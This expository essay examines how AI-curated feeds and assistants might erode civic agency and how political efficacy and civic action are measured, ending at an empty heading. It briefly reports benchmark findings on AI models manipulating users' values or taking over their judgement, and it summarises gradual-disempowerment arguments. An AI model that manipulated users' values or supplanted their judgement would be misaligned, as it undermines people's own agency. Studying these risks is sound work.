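# Measuring gradual loss of civic agency from AI-curated media

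## What civic agency is and how AI-curated media could reduce it

Civic agency is a person's capacity and readiness to influence public decisions, and it can fall even if the person's opinions stay the same. For example, a woman in 2023 wants more money spent on buses, distrusts the mayor and supports a centre-left party. She votes in local elections, writes to her councillor about a route that keeps getting cut, and expects an answer. Three years later her views are the same, but she has stopped voting and writing to her councillor, and she wouldn't expect a reply if she wrote. Researchers who study belief change (a shift in opinions, factual beliefs or vote choice) could interview her in both years and find no change.

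Zu (2026) observes in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* that scholars have mainly evaluated AI models for bias and similar faults, or asked whether AI-written messages change attitudes and behaviour. Most research on AI and politics does not address whether news feeds and chatbots could, over months or years, weaken people's sense that they can influence public life.

### The parts of civic agency

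One part of civic agency is belief in one's own influence, which political scientists call political efficacy. They divide it into internal efficacy, the belief that one can understand and take part in politics, and external efficacy, the belief that institutions respond. Another part is ability, such as knowing which office decides on bus routes, being able to write a letter that gets to the point, or having an evening free for a meeting. A third part is action, such as voting, petitioning, contacting officials or attending meetings.

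People often have some of these parts without the others. Some vote out of habit but think it makes no difference, and others can write excellent letters but have given up sending them. Counting votes would not reveal either problem.

Efficacy is also a belief, but it concerns what a person thinks she can do about issues, facts and candidates, while belief change concerns what she thinks about them. Efficacy also differs from trust, since people who distrust officials may write to them more as a result. It differs from interest too, since many people follow politics closely as spectators and never try to affect the result.

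Researchers who study AI tend to use a broader notion of agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity of a person "to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", which includes fixing a door or changing jobs. Civic agency covers only the part that bears on public decisions. It also depends more on other people, because a letter to the council achieves nothing if nobody there reads it.

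### Recommender systems and AI assistants

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees. It typically uses past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to click on, watch or reply to each candidate post, and puts the most likely ones near the top. Two neighbours who open the same app at the same time therefore see different things. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions and gives advice in conversation. The user has to ask, and usually gets a single written answer instead of the page of links a search engine would return.

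Both reach a large part of humanity. Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where many people only exchange messages, so fewer people than that scroll a ranked feed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, compared with roughly 700 million for ChatGPT in July 2025. At this scale, even a very small average effect on civic agency would involve many people, but these figures don't show whether such an effect exists or in which direction it runs.

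### How civic agency could fall

The most familiar worry is that AI curation will show people more discouraging content. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement will show more scandal, deadlock and insults if these hold attention better than stories like that of a residents' group that got its pedestrian crossing. A user who scrolls past hundreds of discouraging posts a week may conclude that nobody gets anything done in politics, even if her views on the issues don't change.

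Surveys offer some evidence of this mood, but not of its cause. *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* reports that 40% of people worldwide now sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. Among the reasons people gave, 39% mentioned its effect on their mood and 31% said it overwhelmed them. *Survey*, Baltic News' account of the German results, reports a complaint closer to efficacy, with 19% of respondents aged 18 to 24 saying they could do nothing with the information they received. But these are reactions to news in general, and newspapers gave prominence to failure long before ranked feeds existed. The case against this pathway would be strong if people who spent a year with a much less discouraging feed ended up no more confident of their influence than everyone else. It would be stronger still if angry posts led people to attend meetings,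 as anger sometimes does.

AI-curated media could reduce civic agency by displacing other sources of information and contact, even if nothing it shows discourages participation. Time spent on a feed is taken from other activities. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) describes traditional news outlets losing engagement while audiences shift towards social media. Local papers supplied practical information, such as the date of a planning meeting or the name of the councillor responsible. An assistant's answer may also replace a conversation with a person, such as a neighbour who explains a form and might also invite someone to a meeting.

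Zu suggests that assistants take on requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, agency websites, human helpers or "nowhere at all". The effect on civic agency depends heavily on the proportions, because a request diverted from a human helper removes a civic contact, while one that nobody would otherwise have made removes none and may be a gain. Time diaries could help answer much of this question. If time spent with assistants replaced television, and people still met as many neighbours and heard from as many local groups as before, displacement would not explain a fall in civic agency.

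An assistant can also take over the judgement itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear. Short of time, she asks an AI to draft her public comment, and the draft fails to express her position. She can still write a comment of her own, but after several years of relying on the assistant she might lose that ability, or no longer feel entitled to an opinion until the assistant has supplied one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines far more thorough delegation, in which a "digital twin", a personalised model of someone's political preferences, acts as that person's assistant or intermediary in democratic processes.

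Assistants differ in how much they encourage this. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. In the deferral test, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, gives reasons why it should, and says she will act on the answer. Another AI model then scores the reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied across behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation.

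The benchmark grades replies to invented users, so it cannot show that any real person lost or gained agency, and its tests are not specifically about politics. Evidence against the delegation pathway would have to come from real users. If people who had relied on an assistant for two years could still work out what a ballot measure would do and write their own objection without it, and still made the effort to, then delegation would have saved them time without reducing their civic agency.

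The pathways so far begin with changes in citizens, but the loss of agency could also begin with institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep large systems such as states and economies roughly in line with their interests partly through explicit control, like voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems cannot run without human participation. A government that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reasons beyond elections to keep them content. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence shrinks, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken without any sudden seizure of power. In such a state, a citizen's declining sense of influence would reflect a real loss of influence.

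This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how governments treat the people who write to them. A more modest version of the argument requires only today's assistants. If a letter to a councillor takes no effort to write, councillors may receive so many that each one counts for less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide into powerlessness without serious conflict. This seems right as a criticism of any scenario that presents the slide as the natural course of events. But the resistance he describes is itself civic agency, and it works only as long as enough people believe that organising is worth the trouble, a belief the other pathways could weaken.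 If the agencies that automated most still answered letters, and still changed decisions after complaints as often as before, the political part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would have little support at present levels of AI.

### How civic agency could rise

The same systems could also increase civic agency, and we at least have data on what people ask them for. Zu analysed 4.30 million conversations with AI models from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that includes questions about benefits and complaints to agencies as well as elections. People asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions.

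Easier access to information is the simplest of the possible benefits. A voter who would never read forty pages on a ballot measure may read an explanation of it and ask two questions about the part that affects her rent. That could raise both her ability and her internal efficacy. Zu's data cannot show whether it does, because they consist of requests. They also come from people who agreed to data collection, used a public testing site or chose to share their chats, so they are a poor guide to citizens in general. The benefit would look illusory if, a year later, regular users knew no more than comparable people about who decides what, or if nearly all the political questions came from people who were already well informed.

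AI assistants also make petitioning easier. Institutions recognise grievances only in certain forms, such as a petition, a complaint or an appeal, and many people with grievances cannot write these documents. An assistant can draft one in a minute, even in an official language the user barely writes.

Similar tools exist for groups. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the work of Strohmenger, who draws on ten years with the community around Consul Democracy, a platform for digital citizen participation. He says AI can help to group similar ideas, translate, moderate and support people in writing proposals, but he also warns of biased black boxes and shifts of power. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and Bakker (2026) address the long-standing difficulty of combining broad participation, serious deliberation and political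 equality. They argue that an AI mediator which helps people with diverse viewpoints find common ground might ease this difficulty, because it could work with far more participants than a human facilitator can. They add that this still needs considerable empirical and technical work. The case for easier petitioning as a gain in civic agency would be weaker if the extra petitions came from people who already petitioned, or if officials responded to the increase by reading less of what they received.

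Chatbots can also help people deal with government agencies, which may matter most to those who have never thought of themselves as political. Dealing with an agency means finding out the rules, complying with them and putting up with the stress, and these burdens deter eligible people from claiming benefits or contesting decisions. They fall hardest on those with the fewest resources. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes people for whom chatbots had lowered such burdens. The researchers used diaries, interviews and home and office visits to study 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. With a chatbot's help he learned what to ask, began to test the clinicians' expertise, and no longer felt that things were out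 of his control.

His case was not typical. Participants often felt more capable at tasks, at thinking or in their relationships, but less often felt better able to deal with institutions. Personal gains rarely came with any sense of power over society's direction. One German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. The study comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which sells a chatbot. It recruited people who had already made AI part of their lives, so it provides little evidence about those who tried it and stopped. The researchers also warn that a feeling of agency may not lead to material effects or lasting capacity. If appeals written with an assistant succeeded no more often than others, or if people won their benefit but remained just as sure that government ignores them, the assistant would have helped them without increasing their civic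 agency.

An assistant could both increase and reduce the same person's civic agency. It might help the woman get her bus pass, but also save her the visit to the advice centre where somebody used to persuade her to vote. An average effect near zero could therefore include many gains and losses that offset each other.

### When a fall in efficacy is not a harm

Heavy users of feeds could lose political efficacy without anything having gone wrong with them, because external efficacy is a judgement about institutions, and a low judgement may be correct. If the woman's councillor stopped answering letters in 2024, she has learned something true, and if she learned it from a feed, the feed helped her. It would be worse if an app raised people's efficacy scores by making them feel heard by a council that throws their letters away, because the app would be misleading them. A change in efficacy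 is therefore hard to interpret without some record of what the institutions were doing at the time, such as how many letters they answered and how often a complaint changed a decision.

A person may also withdraw from civic life simply because she prefers to do something else. Sharma and colleagues stress that people can defer to others or lose a skill without being disempowered. A sailor who has GPS, for example, loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. By this definition, a woman who correctly sees that the council ignores her and decides to spend her evenings with her children is not disempowered. Her civic agency has still fallen, because she is less ready to act.

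Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles the matter. Much depends on whether she could return to civic life. If the council proposed to close her street and she knew what to do and did it, her withdrawal looks like a choice. It looks less like one if she no longer knew where to begin or no longer thought to try. Even if she is content, there is a further harm to others, because when enough people stop writing to officials, officials have less reason to listen to those who still do.

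### Terms for comparing people and measuring change

Heavy users of feeds and chatbots differ from light users in age, work, free time and other ways, any of which might explain a difference in civic agency. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets, for example, a changed feed. In a large enough study, the groups are then alike on average in everything else. The people who carry on as usual form the control group, which shows what would have happened anyway, for instance because of an election. Beacock and colleagues followed 51 chatbot users without a control group, which is one reason the users' reports of growing capability cannot establish that the chatbots caused it.

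To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), which describe how far people's scores typically are from the average. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their say in what government does from 1 to 5, and the answers have an average of 3 and an SD of 1. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie between 2 and 4. A fall of 0.05 SD would lower the average to 2.95, as would happen if one person in twenty gave a rating one point lower and everyone else's answer stayed the same.

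In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see that one woman stopped voting while her neighbour started. Surveys that draw a new sample each year might show only that turnout held steady. Panel data also let researchers look for a within-person effect, which is a change in someone relative to her own usual level. The data do not by themselves reveal the cause of that change, because the woman may have begun using an AI assistant in the same month that she moved to night shifts.

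## How political efficacy and civic action are measured

The survey questions behind most research on political efficacy date from 1952, when Angus Campbell and his colleagues at the University of Michigan added a few statements about ordinary people's influence to their election survey, later known as the American National Election Studies (ANES). According to Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008), the group chose the statements because they thought them relevant to the politics of the time, and did not derive them from a theory. For the four that lasted, respondents said whether they agreed that public officials don't care what people like them think, that voting is the only way they can have a say, that they have no say in what the government does, and that politics can seem too complicated for them to understand. In *The Voter Decides* (1954), Campbell, Gurin and Miller treated the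 answers as signs of a single attitude, "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact".

The statements mix internal and external efficacy, a distinction that Robert Lane drew in 1959 and George Balch confirmed with survey data in 1974. A woman who disagrees that voting is her only way to have a say may be confident of her own skills (internal efficacy) or may know that her council reads letters (external efficacy). In some analyses of the old statements, internal and external scores have correlated at more than 0.9, where 1 would mean that each score predicted the other perfectly.

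In *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) tested four new questions that covered only internal efficacy. They found that the answers reflected a single attitude, distinct from both external efficacy and trust, and that this held across the main subgroups of respondents. Changing how the interviewers presented the questions made no difference. External efficacy has been harder to measure, partly because a person may think well of her country's institutions and badly of the politicians now running them.

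### From answers to a score

Many surveys have room for only a few questions on efficacy. In *An English-language adaptation and validation of the Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)*, Groskurth, Nießen and colleagues (2021) tested a four-statement scale that takes less than 30 seconds to complete. Two statements measure internal efficacy, including "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues", and two measure external efficacy, including "Politicians care about what ordinary people think". Respondents answer from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"), and researchers average each pair. If the woman who used to write to her councillor answers 4 and 3 to the internal statements and 2 and 1 to the external ones, she scores 3.5 for internal efficacy and 1.5 for external.

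Other scales add up the answers. EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists a score range of 0 to 16 for the four questions that Niemi and colleagues tested, which works out to 0 to 4 points each.

Groskurth and colleagues advise against combining internal and external efficacy into one score. The woman's combined score would be an unremarkable 2.5, which would not show that she trusts her own judgement but expects nothing from politicians. Earlier studies that they review also link willingness to protest to high internal efficacy combined with low external efficacy. A feed that persuaded people that officials ignore them might therefore lead some of them to protest, and it would be hard to see why from a combined score.

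The external scale can also miss a decline, because a person who already answers 1, the lowest option, cannot report any further loss. In Groskurth and colleagues' samples, answers to the external statements averaged about 2.1 in the United Kingdom and 2.0 in Germany, close to the bottom of the scale.

Several large surveys regularly include questions about efficacy. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) sets out two questions each on internal and external efficacy, including one on how far the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". Understanding Society's *Questionnaire Module Main Survey* shows that Britain's household panel still uses some of the old ANES statements. The LISS Data Archive's *Politics and Values* describes a Dutch panel that also covers both kinds of efficacy. Changes to a questionnaire can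 make it harder to compare answers over time. *Public Offices Don't Care*, a page that charts the ANES answers, records that the survey dropped the opening words "I don't think" from its statement about officials, and that it added "neither agree nor disagree" only in 1988, so people no longer had to choose a side. Part of any change in the answers around those years may therefore come from the questionnaire.

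These questions mostly concern what one person can do. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can bring about change. Someone who no longer expects her own letters to have any effect may still think that a residents' association could succeed. Survey questions about "ordinary people" or "ordinary citizens" come close to measuring this belief. In one American survey by the Pew Research Center, 70% of people with a postgraduate degree said that voting gives people some say in government, compared with 51% of those with no more than a high school diploma. But people at different education levels were equally likely to think that ordinary people could influence government if they made the effort. Maese and Jones, in *Social Media Use Linked to Mixed Views on Democracy*, report that 44% of Americans who spent five or more hours a day on social media in 2025 thought ordinary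 citizens had at least moderate power to create change, compared with 30% of non-users. A single survey cannot show whether social media raised that belief or attracted people who already held it.

### Reliability and stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is chance, such as a misread question or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 4. Researchers can estimate reliability by checking whether people answer similar questions similarly on the same day. By this standard, Groskurth and colleagues' short scales did well, with values between 0.84 and 0.88. Researchers can also repeat the questions before opinions have had much time to change. After three to four weeks, internal scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.83 in the United Kingdom and 0.87 in Germany, but external scores correlated at only 0.68 and 0.75. These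 retests involved just over a hundred people in each country, so the figures are approximate.

Internal efficacy seems to be more stable over time than external efficacy. Alscher and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy*, studied 444 German pupils who were about 13 at the start, using a model that separates measurement error from real change. A pupil who was 1 SD above average on internal efficacy in the first year would be expected to be about 0.63 SD above average a year later, compared with 0.36 SD for external efficacy. Adults may be steadier than 13-year-olds, but *Measuring Traits and States in Public Opinion Research* (2014), which used panel data from the 2009 German election, also found that internal efficacy resembled a lasting trait while external efficacy depended noticeably on the situation.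 Researchers would therefore have to distinguish a slow decline in external efficacy from the fluctuations that elections and scandals cause. A stable ranking also does not rule out a decline, because everyone's score could fall by half a point without changing their rank.

When two interviews a year apart agree poorly, either the questions are unreliable or people have changed. Because studies of the original four statements reached contradictory conclusions about this, McPherson, Welch and Clark (1977) re-examined the statements in *The Stability and Reliability of Political Efficacy* using path analysis, which traces assumed causal links between measures. A third interview helps separate the two explanations. If reliability is *r* and the yearly stability of people's true standing is *s*, scores one year apart should correlate at *r* × *s*, and scores two years apart at *r* × *s*². If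 the observed correlations are 0.48 and 0.384, dividing the second by the first gives a stability of 0.8, so reliability must be 0.6. The calculation assumes that reliability and yearly stability stay constant and that people don't simply remember their earlier answers.

Low reliability makes every effect look smaller. Suppose that a year of heavy feed use lowers true external efficacy by 0.05 SD, and that the scale has a reliability of 0.6. Chance variation makes the spread of observed scores 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, times that of true scores, so the observed effect shrinks to 0.05 × √0.6, or about 0.039 SD. The required sample size rises with the inverse square of the effect, so the study would need 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as many people as one with a perfectly reliable scale. With a reliability of 0.83, it would need only 1.2 times as many. Adding a few questions to improve reliability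 may therefore cost less than surveying thousands more people.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for changes in individuals. With a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.48 between years, only (0.6 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or 23%, of the variation in people's year-to-year changes reflects real change. Averages over thousands of people can still reveal an effect, because chance errors largely cancel out. But a researcher who selected the people whose scores fell most would mainly be selecting people whose scores fell because of measurement error.

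### Whether a question still means the same

A fall in average efficacy is informative only if the questions mean the same to people at the end of a study as they did at the start. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it by imposing increasingly strict conditions. They first check that the same questions belong together at both times, then that each question is as closely tied to the underlying attitude as before. Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance, which means that people with the same underlying efficacy give the same average answer at both times. The strictest test adds the condition that the amount of random error is the same.

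Questions about political efficacy have measured the same thing fairly consistently over time. In the master's thesis *Measurement Invariance of Political Efficacy*, De Rongé (2024) tested the European Social Survey's questions across three rounds and found scalar invariance in every country except Austria and Poland. Scalar invariance did not hold between countries, although the discrepancies were small. The survey draws new respondents each round, so the result over time applies to whole populations rather than individuals. Alscher and Costa followed the same pupils for a year, and their questions met the strictest condition for invariance.

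People who start using an AI assistant could still be an exception. A woman rating her understanding of political issues may think at first of what she can work out alone, and two years later of what she can work out with a chatbot. The usual tests could miss this change, because if her answers to all the questions about internal efficacy rise together, it looks the same as a real gain in confidence. Researchers would have to ask her what she had in mind, or state in the question whether help counts.

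### Counting civic acts

Voting is the civic act that researchers can check most easily, because many American election offices keep records of who voted, though not for whom. Survey answers are less reliable. Democracy Fund (2025) notes that the US Census Bureau's survey overstates turnout by at least a few percentage points, even though its official estimates count everyone who doesn't answer as a non-voter. The gap tends to be largest in midterm elections. Academic surveys can overstate turnout by more. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* reports a gap of at least 15 points in two major studies of the 2016 election, and cites a review of 130 studies in 43 countries that found an average gap of 13 points. This is partly because people who answer surveys vote more than people who don't, and being interviewed about politics may also prompt someone to vote.

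False claims of voting also make real effects look smaller. The Pew Research Center compared registered voters' answers about 2014 with official records and found that 75% said they had voted but only 63% had a record of it. Nearly everyone with a record also reported voting, so about a third of those without one must have falsely said they voted. If a feed lowered real turnout from 60% to 58%, and a third of non-voters in each group claimed to have voted, reported turnout would fall from 73.3% to 72%, and the 2-point effect would be measured as 1.3 points.

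The bias could also differ between the groups. *Validation* finds that the same types of people misreport their vote across different studies, and disputes an earlier claim that self-reports are as accurate as records. Educated people and those interested in politics are especially likely to misreport. A feed that made people more interested in politics could therefore raise reported turnout even if no more people voted.

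Official records also have gaps. For the 2020 election, the Pew Research Center matched 97% of its eligible panel members to at least one voter file and assumed that the rest had not voted. It had to rely on self-reports in Utah, where residents can keep their voting history private. The resulting errors are much smaller than those in most surveys, so records are the better source where researchers can get them.

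Turnout would be a poor sole outcome measure even if the records were perfect. It shows only whether a person voted in each election, which depends partly on habit and on how close the race is. The records also leave out residents who are too young to vote or lack citizenship, though these residents can petition and attend meetings.

Other acts are better indicators of effort but are harder to count. Officials rarely share their correspondence with researchers, so studies of who contacts them usually depend on people's memories. The typical yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a one-click form email from a two-year correspondence about a bus route. AI assistants make the count harder to interpret, since a rise in letters may mean only that letters have become easier to write.

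Signing a petition is easier still, and it does little to predict what the signer will do next. Alscher and Costa asked pupils how often they signed petitions, joined demonstrations or boycotted products. Doing any one of these did not reliably predict doing it again a year later, but a measure combining all three was moderately stable. This suggests that a pupil's general readiness to act lasts longer than any particular way of acting, which is a reason to combine several activities in one measure. Online acts belong in that measure too. *How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation* (2022), which pooled many earlier studies, found that efficacy was as closely associated with online participation as with offline.

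Donation records can give exact amounts and dates, but donating depends heavily on income, and the records often omit small gifts. US federal candidates, for example, generally have to name only donors whose contributions total more than $200. Records of local meetings are less detailed. Minutes may name the people who spoke but omit those who only listened, and residents have little reason to attend when their town has no controversial plans.

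Small effects on rare acts are also hard to detect. If 60% of people vote, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) is about 2.4 percentage points, or one voter in 25. If 5% attend a local meeting, the same fall is about 1.1 points, or more than a fifth of those who attend. If only 1% take part in an activity, it would halve the number of participants. The number of people who regularly take part in local democracy could therefore fall by a tenth while the effect in SD remained tiny, so studies should also report the change in the number of participants.

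Political efficacy and civic action are only loosely connected, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. In Alscher and Costa's main model, pupils with higher internal efficacy participated more a year later, but external efficacy had no clear effect, and participation did not raise either kind of efficacy. A newer scale of political self-efficacy may capture the connection better. *A Translation and Validation of the Perceived Political Self-Efficacy (P-PSE) Scale* reports that the scale explained a further 12% of the variation in people's propensity to participate, beyond what older measures explained.

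### Feeling informed and being informed

Internal efficacy scores reflect people's confidence in their political abilities, which does not always match their competence. In Groskurth and colleagues' samples, people who had more general self-confidence or were more extraverted scored higher on internal efficacy, and women scored lower than men. Education was less strongly related to internal efficacy than general self-confidence was. The study did not test political knowledge, so it cannot show whether high scorers understood politics better.

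Political knowledge probably contributes to internal efficacy. Reichert, in *How Internal Political Efficacy Translates Political Knowledge Into Political Participation*, uses German election data to argue that knowing more about politics raises internal efficacy and, through it, participation. But confidence could also rise without learning, because a feed full of headlines or a fluent answer from an assistant can leave someone feeling informed. *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard*, a Dutch study, links frequent use of recommender systems to people thinking they had seen more political information, and links that perception to higher internal efficacy. How much people thought they had seen may differ greatly from how much they learned.

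Studies of feeds and assistants should therefore pair efficacy questions with tests of knowledge, though the existing tests are imperfect. *Measuring Political Knowledge*, which set out to develop better ones, observed that political science had no generally accepted measure of how much people know. Pietryka and MacIntosh, in *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use*, found that common ANES knowledge scales were not comparable across groups, although a smaller set of the questions was. For the 2024 election, ANES (2025) asked people to name the offices held by politicians such as Mike Johnson and Emmanuel Macron. People who complete the questionnaire at home can look up the answers, and knowing them won't help anyone save a bus route. Questions about which body decides on local transport, or when objections are due, would come closer to measuring civic agency.

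Performance tests measure ability more directly. Researchers could give people a real planning notice and ask them to find the deadline, work out what the plan would change and write an objection, once with the tools they normally use and once without an assistant. Graders could then score the results without knowing which version they were reading. Researchers could repeat the test after a year. Someone who did better with the assistant and no worse without it would have gained ability. If she did better with it but worse without it, the gain would last only as long as she had a reliable assistant. If she felt more capable but did no better either way, only her confidence would have grown.

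## What the dispute over negative campaigning and turnout found

Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about the demobilization hypothesis, the claim that negative campaigns make people less likely to vote. A negative campaign criticises the opponent instead of promoting the candidate who pays for it. Some researchers who tested the hypothesis also asked about political efficacy. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007), in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, pooled 111 studies and found no fall in turnout but a small fall in efficacy. Researchers who judged AI-curated media by turnout alone could miss a similar fall in efficacy.

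### The experiments and the Senate races

The dispute began with experiments in Southern California. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) showed residents a recorded newscast with a campaign ad in the commercial break. They randomly assigned viewers to a positive or negative ad with the same audiovisual setting, so the groups differed mainly in the ad's tone. McElroy (1996), in *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says*, reports that the tape lasted 15 minutes and that more than 3,000 people took part. Intention to vote was about 5 percentage points lower among those who saw a negative ad.

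These viewers also became more cynical about whether officials respond to the public, which is a fall in external efficacy. Two of the researchers later published fuller results in a book. Lau and colleagues calculate from it that negative ads lowered intended turnout and internal efficacy by 0.10 SD each, and external efficacy by 0.14 SD.

*Going Negative* (Ansolabehere and Iyengar, 1996), an excerpt from that book, offers three explanations for the lower turnout. Supporters of the attacked candidate may stay at home because that is easier than switching sides. Voters may come to dislike both candidates. Attacks may also weaken people's sense of civic duty and their belief that elections are legitimate. This last explanation is the closest to a loss of civic agency, since people who have lost faith in elections have less reason to vote for anyone. According to the summary of the argument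 in *“Targeted” Advertising and Voter Turnout* (Clinton and Lapinski, 2004), independents should be the most affected, because attacks make them distrust elections and doubt that their own voice counts.

The experiments assigned ads at random, so they are good evidence that tone changed what people said shortly afterwards. They are weaker evidence that negative ads reduced intention to vote by lowering efficacy. Both fell after the same ad, but this does not show that one fall caused the other. The experiments also do not show that anyone who lost the intention to vote after watching a videotaped ad stayed at home on election day.

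The researchers tested the idea outside the laboratory by classifying the 34 Senate races of 1992 by tone. Turnout averaged 57% of the voting-age population in positive races, 52.4% in mixed ones and 49.7% in negative ones. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, turnout was still 4.5 points lower in negative races than in positive ones, close to the experimental result. In negative races, 6% of those who voted for president skipped the Senate contest, compared with 3.3% in positive races.

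The results depended heavily on the adjustment. The twelve states with positive campaigns had only 13% of the country's voting-age population. They included North Dakota, which has no voter registration, and Wisconsin, where people can register on election day, so turnout in those two states would probably have been high whatever the tone of the campaign.

### The challenge to the data and the reply

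Wattenberg and Brians (1996), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, doubted that the tone of one contest among many on the ballot could keep millions of people at home. They used the 1992 ANES survey, which asked people what they remembered of the presidential ads on television. Of respondents who complained of too many negative ads, 82% said they had voted, compared with 76% of everyone else. Of those who recalled a specific attack ad, 84% said they had voted. The difference was largest in groups that usually vote less. People without a high school diploma were 16 percentage points more likely to report voting if they commented on negative ads.

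The survey also contradicted the proposed explanation based on efficacy, since people who recalled negative ads had higher efficacy scores than those who did not. Wattenberg and Brians suggest that attacks on issues people care about may persuade them that politicians are at least trying to address their concerns. But recall is a poor measure of exposure, because someone who already plans to vote, or who is comfortable with politics, is more likely to notice an ad and remember it weeks later. A link between recall and voting remained after the researchers adjusted for education, interest in the campaign, newspaper reading and other factors, but such adjustments cannot remove every difference between attentive and inattentive people. Lau and colleagues also report that in the version published in 1999, which added the 1996 election, recall was associated with only a trivial rise in turnout,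 and with higher efficacy in 1992 but not in 1996.

The criticism of the Senate data was more damaging. When Wattenberg and Brians compared the original dataset with official returns, they found errors in many states. For Ohio, which had a negative race, the dataset showed that 9.4% of presidential voters had skipped the Senate contest, but the official figure was 2.8%. The dataset seemed to include votes for minor candidates in some states but not others. It also omitted absentee ballots on the grounds that those voters had decided before the final burst of advertising, although they were about as likely as other voters to comment on negative ads. In the official returns, almost the same share of voters skipped the Senate contest in positive and negative races. Turnout was still higher in positive races, but the difference was not statistically significant once Wattenberg and Brians accounted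 for registration rules and low turnout in the former Confederacy.

The original researchers, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon, objected in *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data* (1999) that recall is both a cause and a result of political involvement, and that people report it with error. They corrected for this with a two-stage method. Such methods first predict each person's recall from something that affects how many ads people see but has no direct effect on voting, then relate the predicted recall, instead of the reported recall, to turnout. After the correction, they found that negative advertising reduced participation, and they concluded that experiments, surveys and state returns all pointed the same way. The method is sound only if the predictor has no other connection with voting, which data alone can rarely prove.

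The 34 Senate races of 1992 could not settle the dispute, because different analysts got different results from them. Lau and colleagues list three analyses on a common scale, where a negative number means that negative campaigning was associated with lower turnout. The figure is −1.27 for the 1999 reply, −0.60 for a later reanalysis by Deborah Brooks, and −0.04 for Wattenberg and Brians's analysis. These figures describe differences between states, which are much larger in standard deviations than effects on individual people. With so few races, a few choices about which votes to count and which state characteristics to adjust for can produce a large effect or almost none.

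### Estimating exposure without relying on memory

Freedman and Goldstein, in *Measuring Media Exposure and the Effects of Negative Campaign Ads* (1999), estimated exposure by combining respondents' viewing habits with information about where campaigns had placed their ads, rather than asking people which ads they remembered. A woman who watched the evening news every day, in a city where the candidates had bought many slots around it, would get a high exposure score even if she had forgotten every ad. By this measure, negative advertising appeared to make people more likely to vote.

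The study covered the 1997 election for governor of Virginia, and Lau and colleagues convert its results to a rise of 0.24 SD in turnout and a fall of 0.05 SD in internal efficacy. The study had only 290 respondents, so the fall in efficacy could easily be chance. Campaigns buy time in the programmes that likely voters watch, so the rise in turnout could have occurred because the people with the highest exposure scores would have voted anyway.

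A larger experiment by Clinton and Lapinski avoided both problems. They showed real ads from the 2000 presidential campaign to members of a national survey panel recruited by random telephone dialling. Participants watched at home on an internet-connected television device. More than 10,200 eligible voters took part, including a control group that saw no ad. Some groups saw a single ad and others saw competing ads from both sides, as they would in a real campaign. The researchers also questioned people again after the election, which no earlier experiment had done. They found no evidence that negative ads made people less likely to say they intended to vote, and little evidence that the ads affected whether people later said they had voted.

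This experiment is better evidence against the demobilization hypothesis than the surveys, although one or two extra ads may have little effect on someone already heavily exposed to a presidential campaign. Lau and colleagues' catalogue lists only intended and reported turnout as its outcomes, so it provides no evidence on the other half of the original finding, which concerned efficacy.

### What the pooled studies found

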